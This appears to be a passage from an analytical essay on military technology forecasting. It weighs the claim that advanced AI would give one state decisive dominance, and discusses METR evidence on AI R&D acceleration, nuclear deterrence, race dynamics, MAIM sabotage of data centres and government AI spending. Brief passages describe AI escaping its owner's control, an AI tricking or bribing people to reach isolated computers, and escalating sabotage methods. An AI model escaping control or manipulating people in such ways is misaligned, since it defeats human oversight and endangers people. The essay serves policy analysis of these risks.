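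Motivated reasoning means demanding far less evidence for a welcome belief than for an unwelcome one. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, reasoned in nearly this way when he argued that strategic defence was so desirable that the country would find solutions to any problems. Lin also thinks motivated reasoning explains the fallacy of the last move, since American officials had strong reasons to hope that the Soviets could not copy MIRVs. The records give this some support. When the CIA found early signs of a Soviet MIRV programme in June 1969, Kissinger regarded them as a "massive problem" for his effort to prevent a ban, according to Kieninger. He seems to have seen them mainly as a threat to his policy, although they were also evidence against it. But he may have wanted American MIRVs whatever the Soviets did, in which case his error was not really about Soviet abilities.

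Lin's cultural explanation is the American military's "can-do" attitude, which treats persistence as a virtue and doubt as weakness. RAND's review of Future Combat Systems found that managers felt they had to stay positive to keep people motivated instead of dwelling on problems. Abrahamson's remark about SDI expresses the same attitude. But successful programmes need it too. The engineers who made GPS work despite widespread doubts must have been determined, so a can-do culture cannot by itself explain why some projects fail, though it helps to explain why bad ones last so long.

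Competition between the services gives each of them a reason to promise more than its rivals. This explanation fits Future Combat Systems and the rail gun, each tied to one service's idea of its future, but it fits SDI poorly, because the president started it and a separate organisation ran it. The air force was initially reluctant to adopt MIRVs. Green and Long describe officers who disliked replacing one large warhead with several small ones and feared that MIRVs would weaken the case for more missiles. Civilians in the Pentagon pressed them to accept the new warheads and agreed to fund a larger warhead as well. Once arms control was under way, though, the services learned to use it to get new weapons. Kissinger complained that the military had gone quiet after seeing how the talks could bring it a bigger establishment.

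Strategic misrepresentation is the hardest cause to establish, because a sincere believer may make the same promises as a manager protecting a budget. To tell the two apart, we need private records like those that survive for the V-2. Lin relies mainly on public statements, which show that people made inflated claims but not that they were lying. The best-documented deception in these cases was diplomatic, when Nixon offered a ban that he expected the Soviets to refuse.

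### Amara's law

The futurist Roy Amara proposed that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Lin explains this pattern by distinguishing direct uses from indirect ones. Forecasters first concentrate on the obvious use, which often runs into practical difficulties. Over time, engineers solve some of these, and people find uses that nobody had predicted. Kathleen Hicks, a former deputy defense secretary, gave the example of electricity, whose great military value came from radios, radar and computers, and hardly at all from electrocuting enemy soldiers.

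The V-2 fits both halves of the law. The bomber fits fairly well too, since it became much more effective once it had escorts and, later, guided bombs.

The American cases fit the law less neatly. SDI, Future Combat Systems and the rail gun support its first half, but so far there is little sign that anyone underestimated their long-run effects. GPS supports only the second half, because many people underrated it from the beginning. MIRVs did what their designers promised in the short run, but Nixon's government underestimated the harm they would do later. Lasers may yet fit both halves. Lin writes that no country has documented a battlefield kill with one, but Israel announced in May 2025 that its lasers had shot down enemy drones, a much less ambitious and more practical use than destroying ballistic missiles from a 747.

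Amara's law also has no time limit, so a supporter of any failed weapon can say its long run has not arrived yet, and nobody can prove otherwise. People remember the law when a technology like GPS succeeds and forget the many inventions that never found a use. Even where the law holds, it gives a government little reason to buy a weapon early, since other countries may get the long-run benefit, as they did with the V-2.

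## The claim that advanced AI would be decisive, 2014 to 2026

Advocates of missile shields and rail guns promised an advantage in one kind of warfare. The boldest claim about AI is that the first state to build a sufficiently advanced system could overpower every rival and stay dominant indefinitely. Nobody can test this directly, because no such system exists. But it depends on several smaller claims, and by late 2026 there was evidence about some of them.

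### From Bostrom to Aschenbrenner

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine cleverer than any person would also be better than people at designing machines, so each generation of machines could build a better one. According to pimpale's blog post *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The book's title refers to AI that far exceeds the best humans across almost all intellectual work. The lead needed for such an advantage depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

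Bostrom's readers soon looked for precedents. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities soon after 1945. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. The small size of the early American stockpile supports this reply. The group also discussed the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires with help from epidemics and many local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became a well-known AI forecaster, answered that an AI could find human allies too. He may be right, but because the Spaniards needed allies and smallpox, their conquests are weak evidence of what technology can do largely by itself.

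In a comment, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calculated that even a thousandfold rise in productivity would leave a billion-dollar project smaller than the world's militaries, which could confiscate what it had built. He agreed that a very fast jump in AI ability might be decisive, especially if it surprised everyone, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Kokotajlo (2019) disagreed, using historical cases in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* to argue that slower progress could also be decisive.

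In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to the United States and China in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. *The Manhattan Trap* (December 2024) and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accepted much of his reasoning about what superintelligence could do but rejected his conclusion that America should race to build it.

### The argument at its strongest

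In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a country can fall behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles and make up for it elsewhere, but could not make up for falling behind in superintelligence. He describes superintelligence as billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than any human, working day and night. They might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

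Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which he estimates that the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. If AI improved itself quickly enough, a lead of a few months might be sufficient.

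*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a similar point when it describes superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation. This is the best answer to the fallacy of the last move from those who believe advanced AI would be decisive. Inventing missiles with multiple warheads did not help American engineers invent the next weapon any faster, so a rival had years to copy them. A state with superintelligence would supposedly develop several more weapons before a rival had answered the first.

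For this to produce lasting dominance, four things have to happen:

1. AI speeds up AI research, so that a small lead becomes a large one.
2. The leader turns its lead in AI into usable military power.
3. That power defeats the rival's nuclear second-strike capability.
4. The rival fails to copy the AI, sabotage it or strike first in time.

These four are not independent. If AI research sped up enormously, the leader would find everything else on the list easier, so it would be a mistake to estimate each probability separately and multiply them. A leader could also gain a great deal without complete dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would leave rivals at the leader's mercy, from "subnuclear dominance", which would let the leader subdue adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence. Better drones or a devastating cyberweapon might bring subnuclear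 dominance. Only a strategic monopoly would make coming second as intolerable as the case for racing requires.

### Does AI speed up AI research?

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tracked the "time horizon" of AI models for METR, an independent evaluator. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. In November, METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

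Besides long programming tasks, research requires deciding which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately by giving 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. Each model could only describe experiments and interpret the results, while the same second AI wrote the code in every run. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the models were compared with the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic, matched the experts' results with 2.3 times less computing time, at about a thirtieth of the cost. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

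The same experiment gives reason for caution. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and measured only the quality of the final results, progress had not accelerated. Final scores relative to the experts had doubled every 14.6 months across the whole period. So the models were getting much faster at reaching good results, but were more slowly extending the limits of what anyone could achieve. Jaffe and Sherburn had also chosen problems with quick, clear feedback, which suit AI.

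Models do worse when nobody can check the answer quickly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other human researchers and 50 per cent for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature available in 2025, then compared them with what scientists published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but fell far short on concrete approaches. This test penalises proposals that differ from human work, even if they are better. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful.

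The best evidence about research as a whole comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), whose evaluators had unusual access to the company. They concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the evaluators saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

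AI progress could double in pace without continuing to accelerate. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which produces better AI. The METR findings convinced him that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He is much less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because experiments need computer chips as well as ideas, and a shortage of chips could hold researchers back. If it did, he would expect full automation to make progress only two or three times faster.

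The difference matters a great deal for the length of a lead. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, a fixed number of months behind. The gap in time never changes, but each month of it is worth more as progress speeds up:

lead in years of ordinary progress = lead in calendar years × how many times faster than before technology is advancing

If AI progress doubles in speed, a six-month lead equals a year of progress at the old pace, and if it triples, a year and a half. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human, and suggest that even a tenfold speed-up overall would fit a decade of AI development into a year. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at the old pace. If progress later slowed, the rival would catch up again. A small lead therefore becomes a large one only if progress accelerates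 well beyond anything METR has measured, and the leader has to use that lead before the acceleration ends.

### From research to military power

The same formula applies to Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War. A century of progress in under a decade is at least ten times the normal pace. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would be worth the 20 to 30 years he thinks the coalition had over Iraq, but a lead of six months would be worth only five years. For six months to be worth 20 years, military technology would have to advance at 40 times the normal pace.

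But the coalition's lead in 1991 came from years of building aircraft and bombs and training people to use them, as well as from better designs. A superintelligence might design a superb weapon in an afternoon, but its owner would still have to make thousands of copies.

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts that AGI, which need not be far cleverer than people, would bring real military benefits. He doubts that they would be decisive against another great power, partly because adversaries adapt. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones with jamming and simple nets. Armies also disperse, hide and avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist will sometimes lose. Germany beat France in 1940 by outwitting it, but the plan was a gamble that could have ended with the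 German army surrounded. An AGI could perhaps find the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail.

A believer in superintelligence would say that adapting takes time, and that the leader could invent new weapons faster than the rival could find answers. This is reasonable if the gap between them is large enough. Iraq had months to prepare in 1991, and the preparation did little good. Weisiger says that militaries unprepared for modern battle should not fight an elite opponent. So he and the believers disagree mainly about how large the gap would become, which again depends on the speed of AI research.

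Weisiger also argues that production would limit the advantage of speed. Firepower in a war between great powers is so intense that no system survives long on the battlefield, so an army that relied on AI would need constant replacements and could fight only as fast as its factories could supply them.

Aschenbrenner's answer is that robots would build the factories and then more robots. He thinks economic growth could reach tens of per cent a year, enough to produce billions of drones. But this would take time too. If two economies started at equal size, and one grew at 30 per cent a year and the other at 5 per cent, the first would be more than eight times as large as the second after ten years, which would probably be overwhelming. After two years it would be only about one and a half times as large. Industrial growth therefore supports the claim that a long lead would be decisive, but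 gives little support to the claim that a lead of a few months would be.

For a short lead, Aschenbrenner relies on methods that need less production, such as hacking, small drone swarms and biological weapons. Hacking is the most plausible of these, and Weisiger agrees that AGI would probably outdo humans by the largest margin there. But he points out that Russia has not disabled Ukraine, despite having every reason to use its full cyber arsenal. Attackers also have no reliable way to reach computers that are physically disconnected from networks. A believer could reply that we can learn little about superhuman hackers from human ones, or that an AI could trick or bribe someone with access to an isolated machine. That might work against some systems, but disabling a whole country's armed forces would require succeeding against nearly all of them at once.

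### Nuclear retaliation

Weisiger's strongest objection is that nuclear weapons would still exist. They are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, and a single one that got through could do intolerable damage. He finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike.

Aschenbrenner thinks advanced AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. He expects better sensors to find the quietest submarines and mobile launchers. He thinks swarms of mouse-sized drones might reach nuclear forces undetected and sabotage them, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every missile. He cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders stopped 99 per cent of 300 missiles.

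Interception on that scale was impressive against conventional missiles. If all 300 had carried nuclear warheads, the same success rate would have let three through. The number to expect in a real exchange is:

warheads arriving = rival's warheads × share that survives the first strike × share that gets past the defences

Suppose the rival has 500 warheads, and the attacker destroys 95 per cent of them before launch and intercepts 90 per cent of the rest. On average, two or three still arrive. If each warhead's fate were independent, the attacker would have only about an 8 per cent chance of stopping every warhead. To have a 95 per cent chance, it would need to destroy 99 per cent before launch and intercept 99 per cent of the rest. The warheads' fates would not actually be independent, since a single undetected submarine could fire many of them.

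Nobody could properly rehearse a disarming strike, which would have to work the first time. The airborne laser passed its test and still proved impractical, and a disarming strike would be vastly more complicated. A superintelligence might be able to run far better simulations than we can, or to cut the links between leaders and their missiles instead of hunting for every warhead. Even then, the attacking government would have to risk its cities on the AI's own assurance that the plan would work.

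The rival could meanwhile make itself harder to disarm. It could keep more submarines at sea, build more warheads, or prepare to launch on warning, as the Soviet Union did when American missiles became more threatening. These measures would also take time, but some could begin years before any superintelligence existed. They would make accidental war more likely, so belief in this part of the argument could do harm even if it were unfounded.

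### What victory would bring

Weisiger's last objection is that beating an army does not give the winner political control. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. AI propaganda might backfire, since people who suspect a message comes from an enemy machine may resist more stubbornly. He adds that nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons.

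One reply is Aschenbrenner's argument that a dictator with superintelligence could police a population using millions of obedient robots, mass surveillance and nearly perfect lie detectors. That would remove some of the obstacles that defeated the Americans, who depended on local allies and on voters at home. But it would also require an enormous number of robots in a foreign country, so production would again be a problem.

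The winner of an AI race may not need to govern other countries. Amadori and colleagues describe believers in decisive AI who would use the advantage mainly to stop rival AI programmes, by threat or by force. In a gentler version, the United States would make its victory obvious, then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits on AI. Preventing one activity is much easier than running a country. Even so, the winner would have to find every hidden computing site, and American officials during the nuclear monopoly had no way to find Soviet laboratories. Better surveillance might solve this, but only if it came early enough in the winner's lead.

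### How long a lead lasts

Aschenbrenner thought a lead in AI could be decisive, yet he was surprisingly pessimistic about America's ability to keep one. In 2024 he judged Chinese models to be at best comparable with those of second-tier American laboratories, but he thought China could catch up by building more computing capacity and stealing American technology. China's best home-made AI chip was only two or three times worse for the money than an equivalent American one, and in a decade the country had added about as much electricity capacity as the whole United States had. He thought security at American laboratories was so weak that Chinese spies could take the key algorithms or even a finished model. If China stole an automated AI researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion, perhaps with fewer precautions.

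Events since have supported his warning that American leads may be short. By late 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were some months behind the best American ones. One way to keep up is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

How long a lead lasts depends little on whether China keeps up by distilling American models or by doing its own research. Distillation lets China follow quickly, but it may have trouble overtaking that way. If it relies mostly on its own research, it can follow without American help and might pull ahead.

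This evidence is limited because distillation requires a model that people can use, and comparisons usually cover public models. A company that kept its best system to itself could build a larger lead than outsiders would see. It would give up the income from selling the system and would still have to keep out spies, as the Manhattan Project failed to do. But a government racing for dominance might accept both drawbacks, so a gap of some months between public models does not prove that a secret gap would be equally short.

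Leads among American companies have not lasted either. According to an investor presentation that Amadori and colleagues quote, Anthropic once predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch later. It is too early to judge that forecast, but in October 2026 Jaffe and Sherburn still counted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI among the frontier, so at least no single company was far ahead of all the others.

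A lead of months could be decisive only if AI progress became many times faster than it is now and the leader could then win with weapons that need little manufacturing. A lead of two or three years could be decisive with much less acceleration and with weapons that need more manufacturing, but nothing in the recent record suggests that such a lead is available. The case for racing therefore depends mostly on the most extreme forecasts of acceleration.

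### Why a race might defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the assumptions behind the race, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are reasonably rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that if these assumptions are true, a race is extremely dangerous even for the state that expects to win.

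One danger is war, because a rival that expects to be at America's mercy has good reason to attack America's AI project before it succeeds. If the rival can steal the technology instead, it has less reason to attack, but then America loses its lead. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid both outcomes. The rival might not understand what is at stake, in which case it isn't racing and America doesn't need to race against it. America might keep its progress secret, which would be hard because the data centres are so large. Or the rival might hold back because it thinks it could win, which means the race is close and nobody has time to be careful.

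The other dangers would remain even without a war. A system that can overpower great powers would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and progress fast enough to give a decisive advantage would leave little time to test the means of controlling it. If control succeeded, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so an American project meant to protect democracy could end it.

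Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to show restraint. They illustrate it with invented payoffs. If both states hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table, read in the usual order, gives the 2 to the state that holds back, which would contradict their text.) If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when:

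10p > 2p + 1 × (1 − p)

This is true whenever p is above one in nine, so a state would need only slight confidence in its rival. Katzke and Futerman therefore think inspections could be far from perfect and still support a treaty.

The result depends heavily on the payoffs. If being left behind is worth −50 instead of 0, because the loser ends up at the winner's mercy, a state should hold back only if it is at least 86 per cent sure that its rival will too. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, because the winner expected to control its AI and enjoy the results, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. The problem would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and trusting the rival would not give a state enough reason to hold back.

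Their own example shows how a government might reason its way into racing. If American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't, they will build it, provided they consider the two outcomes equally bad. To change their minds, a treaty would have to cut the chance of Chinese success to below 10 per cent. That seems a more useful test of a treaty than whether it could catch all cheating. Aschenbrenner thinks no treaty could do it, since a country could break out too quickly and would gain too much. Katzke and Futerman reply that the computing centres would be easy to see, although they admit this may change if developers learn to spread training across many sites or need fewer chips.

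*The Manhattan Trap* shows that someone who expects AI to give a decisive advantage needs two further beliefs to justify racing: that they can control the AI, and that the rival would be too frightened of nuclear war to attack. The paper does not prove that racing is irrational for someone who is confident of both. But making the technology more powerful does not strengthen the case for either belief, because losing control would do more harm and the rival would have a stronger motive to attack.

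### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors also expect rivals to attack a project that threatens them, but they hope the threat of attack will keep the peace. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, no state would try to build superintelligence for itself, because it would expect its rivals to wreck the project.

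The rivals could start by spying, then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. If that was not enough, they could openly disrupt a data centre's cooling or power supply with a cyberattack, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Defence would be difficult. Spies and hackers could still get into a large data centre built underground, and Hendrycks and his colleagues estimate that building one would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

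Frontier AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage. A frontier data centre is huge, needs a great deal of electricity and depends on thousands of fragile components. Governments have also sabotaged technology before, as with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. The threat of sabotage might well delay a reckless project.

Whether it would reliably deter one is less clear. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to respond to an attack that everybody can see. Under MAIM, it would have to act in advance, based on a guess about how close the rival is. American analysts in the 1950s could not count missiles the size of buildings, and an AI model about to improve itself may look like any other from outside. Their mistaken belief in a missile gap led to unnecessary spending, and a similar mistake under MAIM could lead to an unnecessary attack.

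The most covert methods of sabotage are also poor deterrents. Hendrycks and his colleagues note that training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, which gives saboteurs cover. But a developer who mistakes sabotage for a software bug will fix it and carry on. To deter anyone, a state has to make its threat known, which removes some of that cover. Bombing a data centre would get attention, but the target might be a nuclear power that would hit back. A government that considered war and domination equally bad should bomb only if the project was more likely to bring domination than the bombing was to bring war. Bombing a superpower's main data centres would therefore require great confidence in the superintelligence argument.

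Two cases from the early nuclear era offer some evidence about how often governments reach that level of confidence. Hendrycks and his colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, nor had it attacked the Soviet programme in the 1940s. In both cases it accepted that a rival would acquire the most powerful weapon in existence. A believer could reply that a few enemy bombs can be deterred, whereas a superintelligence could not be, so the comparison understates the pressure to act. That is fair, but leaders would have to be convinced of the difference before they had seen it.

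The proposal is also somewhat inconsistent. Hendrycks and his colleagues dismiss a voluntary pause in AI development because, without a way to verify it, each side would suspect the other of secret work. Yet MAIM requires each side to know enough about the other's secret work to sabotage it at the right moment. If spies can do that, they can also catch many violations of a treaty. Hendrycks and his colleagues partly accept this, since they suggest using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections and want both sides to agree on which projects are acceptable. With those additions, MAIM begins to resemble the treaty that Katzke and Futerman want, with sabotage as the penalty for breaking it.

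Sabotage might also get harder as the leader's AI improves. A system that can find weaknesses in an enemy's computers can also find and repair them in its owner's, and it can help catch spies. A rival would then do better to act early, because sabotage may no longer be possible by the time it has proof of the danger. But early on, the danger is least certain and an attack is hardest to justify.

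## Government spending on AI under the idea of a race, 2017 to 2026

Governments began acting on the idea that AI would be decisive long before anyone could test it. Between 2017 and 2026, American officials increasingly described AI as a race with China, and used this to justify military budgets, export controls and lighter regulation. The Pentagon's AI budget stayed small compared with the Manhattan Project's. Private companies supplied most of the money for AI, so the defence budget shows only a small part of what the idea of a race has changed.

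### How the race entered policy

In July 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a national AI plan. The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to build a first-mover advantage, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The plan's targets were for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council also wanted AI to strengthen national defence.

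China also used the language of competition, but its State Council stressed economic growth, an ageing population and public services as well, and it expected companies to choose which technologies to pursue. It admitted that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Its target of a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) by 2030 referred to the size of the industry, not government spending.

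Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to this plan. People selling AI soon appealed to those fears. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers in 2017 that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was under way in China, and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. Dornberger had pointed to American rocketry in much the same way, and Altman, like him, may have believed what he said.

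In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how officials who had worried about the misuse of AI in general came to focus on China and what it might do if it reached AGI first. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad controls on exports of advanced chips. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Trump administration opened its July 2025 AI action plan by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI.

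The Pentagon adopted the same language on 9 January 2026. In an AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Department of Defense, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote of "the AI arms race" and said that "speed wins". He ordered seven "pace-setting projects", including a competition to find new ways of fighting with AI, a network of AI agents for planning and managing battles, and a scheme to give commercial AI models to three million staff. He also wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. The Pentagon is buying AI that companies have already developed and trying to use it faster than its adversaries do, and none of the seven projects is an attempt to build AGI.

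The language grew stronger during 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump proclaiming in September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He also said he was creating an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force, according to the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*.

American officials have disagreed about what winning the AI race would mean. Some senior Biden officials feared that China would reach AGI first and gain lasting dominance, so they tried to deny it chips. Under Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, and David Sacks, then the administration's AI czar, said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that by September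 2025 the administration was planning to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Selling a rival chips that could help it build AGI would be unwise for a government that expected AGI to be decisive, so the administration either did not expect that or thought these chips would make little difference.

This change of goal makes the idea of a race hard to refute. Evidence that China is not trying to build AGI would undermine the case for an AGI Manhattan Project, but it would have no bearing on who is winning a contest for customers.

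### Public and private money

No official figure covers all of either government's AI spending, and the published figures measure different things. In the table, the Pentagon's AI requests come from Transformer, and the Bank of China's plan comes from a reference in Amadori and colleagues. The estimate for China's military comes from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the private totals come from Stanford's AI Index.

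| Source of money | Period | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI request | 2021 | About $0.8 billion | AI programmes |
| Pentagon AI request | 2024 | $1.8 billion | AI programmes |
| Pentagon request for autonomous systems | 2026 | $13.4 billion | Mostly drones and other uncrewed vehicles |
| Chinese military | About 2020 | At least $1.6 billion a year | AI equipment, estimated from published contracts |
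| Bank of China | Five years from 2025 | 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) | Loans and other finance from a state-owned bank |
| Private investors in the United States | 2024 | $109 billion | Investment in AI companies, excluding big firms' own data centres |
| Private investors in China | 2024 | $9 billion | The same |

The Pentagon's 2024 request for AI equals less than half of 1 per cent of its 2026 budget for buying and developing equipment. The Georgetown estimate suggests that China's military was spending sums of the same order of magnitude in about 2020. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI contractor Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. It is unclear what his comparison included, but private investors put about twelve times as much into American AI companies as into Chinese ones in 2024. Much of the Bank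 of China's trillion yuan is finance that companies will have to repay, so not all of it counts as public spending.

At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of GDP, equivalent to about $117 billion in 2024. The Pentagon's AI request for that year was 0.006 per cent of GDP, but private investment in American AI companies was 0.37 per cent, excluding the data centres of Microsoft, Google and others. So the share of American GDP invested in AI was already close to the Manhattan Project's peak, with shareholders providing most of the money.

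This makes AI very different from the V-2. If investors have overestimated AI, they will lose their own money first. They also get evidence sooner than Dornberger's superiors did, because customers stop paying for products that don't help them. And the data centres would still be useful even if AI never helped win a battle, whereas a V-2 factory had little use beyond making V-2s.

Private spending still has an opportunity cost, because data centres use electricity, chips and engineers that other industries want. Sales to customers show that today's products are useful, but they are almost no evidence about whether AGI would give a country lasting dominance. A government can regulate a private programme, but it cannot cancel one the way the US government cancelled the rail gun.

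Private money also gives companies a reason to exaggerate. In earlier cases military officers competed for budgets, but now companies also ask the government for contracts, permits and favourable rules. Transformer reports that Palantir, which supplies AI software to armed forces, won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and that Scale AI won a $249 million deal, while both were calling for the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China. In its submission on the action plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

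Companies tend to define winning in ways that suit their own businesses. Nvidia, which sells chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese model developers, wants tighter controls on chips, and its chief executive told the Axios event that selling chips to China was "mortgaging our future". Either company may still be right and sincere. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that AI will soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations, and the company has given similar warnings for years. But a government should not treat a supplier's estimate of the threat as independent evidence.

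### The Manhattan Project as a model

In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, made the same comparison as the 2024 commission, calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and that the government needs time and space to deal with the dangers of advanced AI.

Gibbons, a political scientist, finds the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons useful on one point. The American president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and the heads of a few AI companies can also make decisions that affect millions of people. But nuclear harm follows directly from a leader's order, while much of the harm from AI would come from other people misusing a model after its release. She quotes two other experts who point out that nothing in the nuclear field resembles releasing such a powerful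 technology to the public.

This difference matters for a government that wants to copy the Manhattan Project. General Groves made a product that only one customer could buy, and his scientists could tell from a single test whether they had succeeded. AI companies release a new model every few months, and no agreed test would show that a country had won. An American project on the same scale, at about $117 billion a year, would mostly pay for work that private investors already finance, unless it built something that companies could not or would not build. Such a project might be better protected against spies, but the government could also demand better security from companies.

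In *Against historic normalization* (2026), the historian Adam Tooze objects more broadly that people facing an uncertain future choose historical comparisons with a reassuring ending. The Manhattan Project fits this pattern well, since the Americans got the bomb first. Someone who compares AI with the V-2 would expect a crash programme to turn out very differently.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project can also support a different policy. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the project's real lessons were to attract talent and fund research steadily, and that China is now learning them better than the United States. The scientists who fled Europe were vital to the bomb, but universities and immigration rules could attract talented people without a crash programme or a race.

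### Is China racing to AGI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, is a prominent critic of the belief that countries are racing to dominate AI. In a 2025 paper, which Amadori and colleagues quote, he called the race for global dominance "a fiction" in significant respects, because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He argued that Western companies and politicians promote the strongest versions of the story, and that the real race to AGI is mainly among American companies. Writing for The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke found no sign of a major Chinese investment in a Manhattan-type project. In a 2026 paper, he and three co-authors examined how technology companies had used the race story to influence American policy.

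China's official documents support much of this. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, is about using AI throughout the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions general AI, but only as something whose "development paths" the country will explore. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to electricity and the steam engine. Some leading Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think that an AI must learn by acting in the physical world.

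However, official documents are weak evidence of secret plans. Stalin, for example, did not announce his schedule for building an atomic bomb. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that Beijing's internal deliberations remain opaque, so scholars have to infer its aims from public statements and rule changes.

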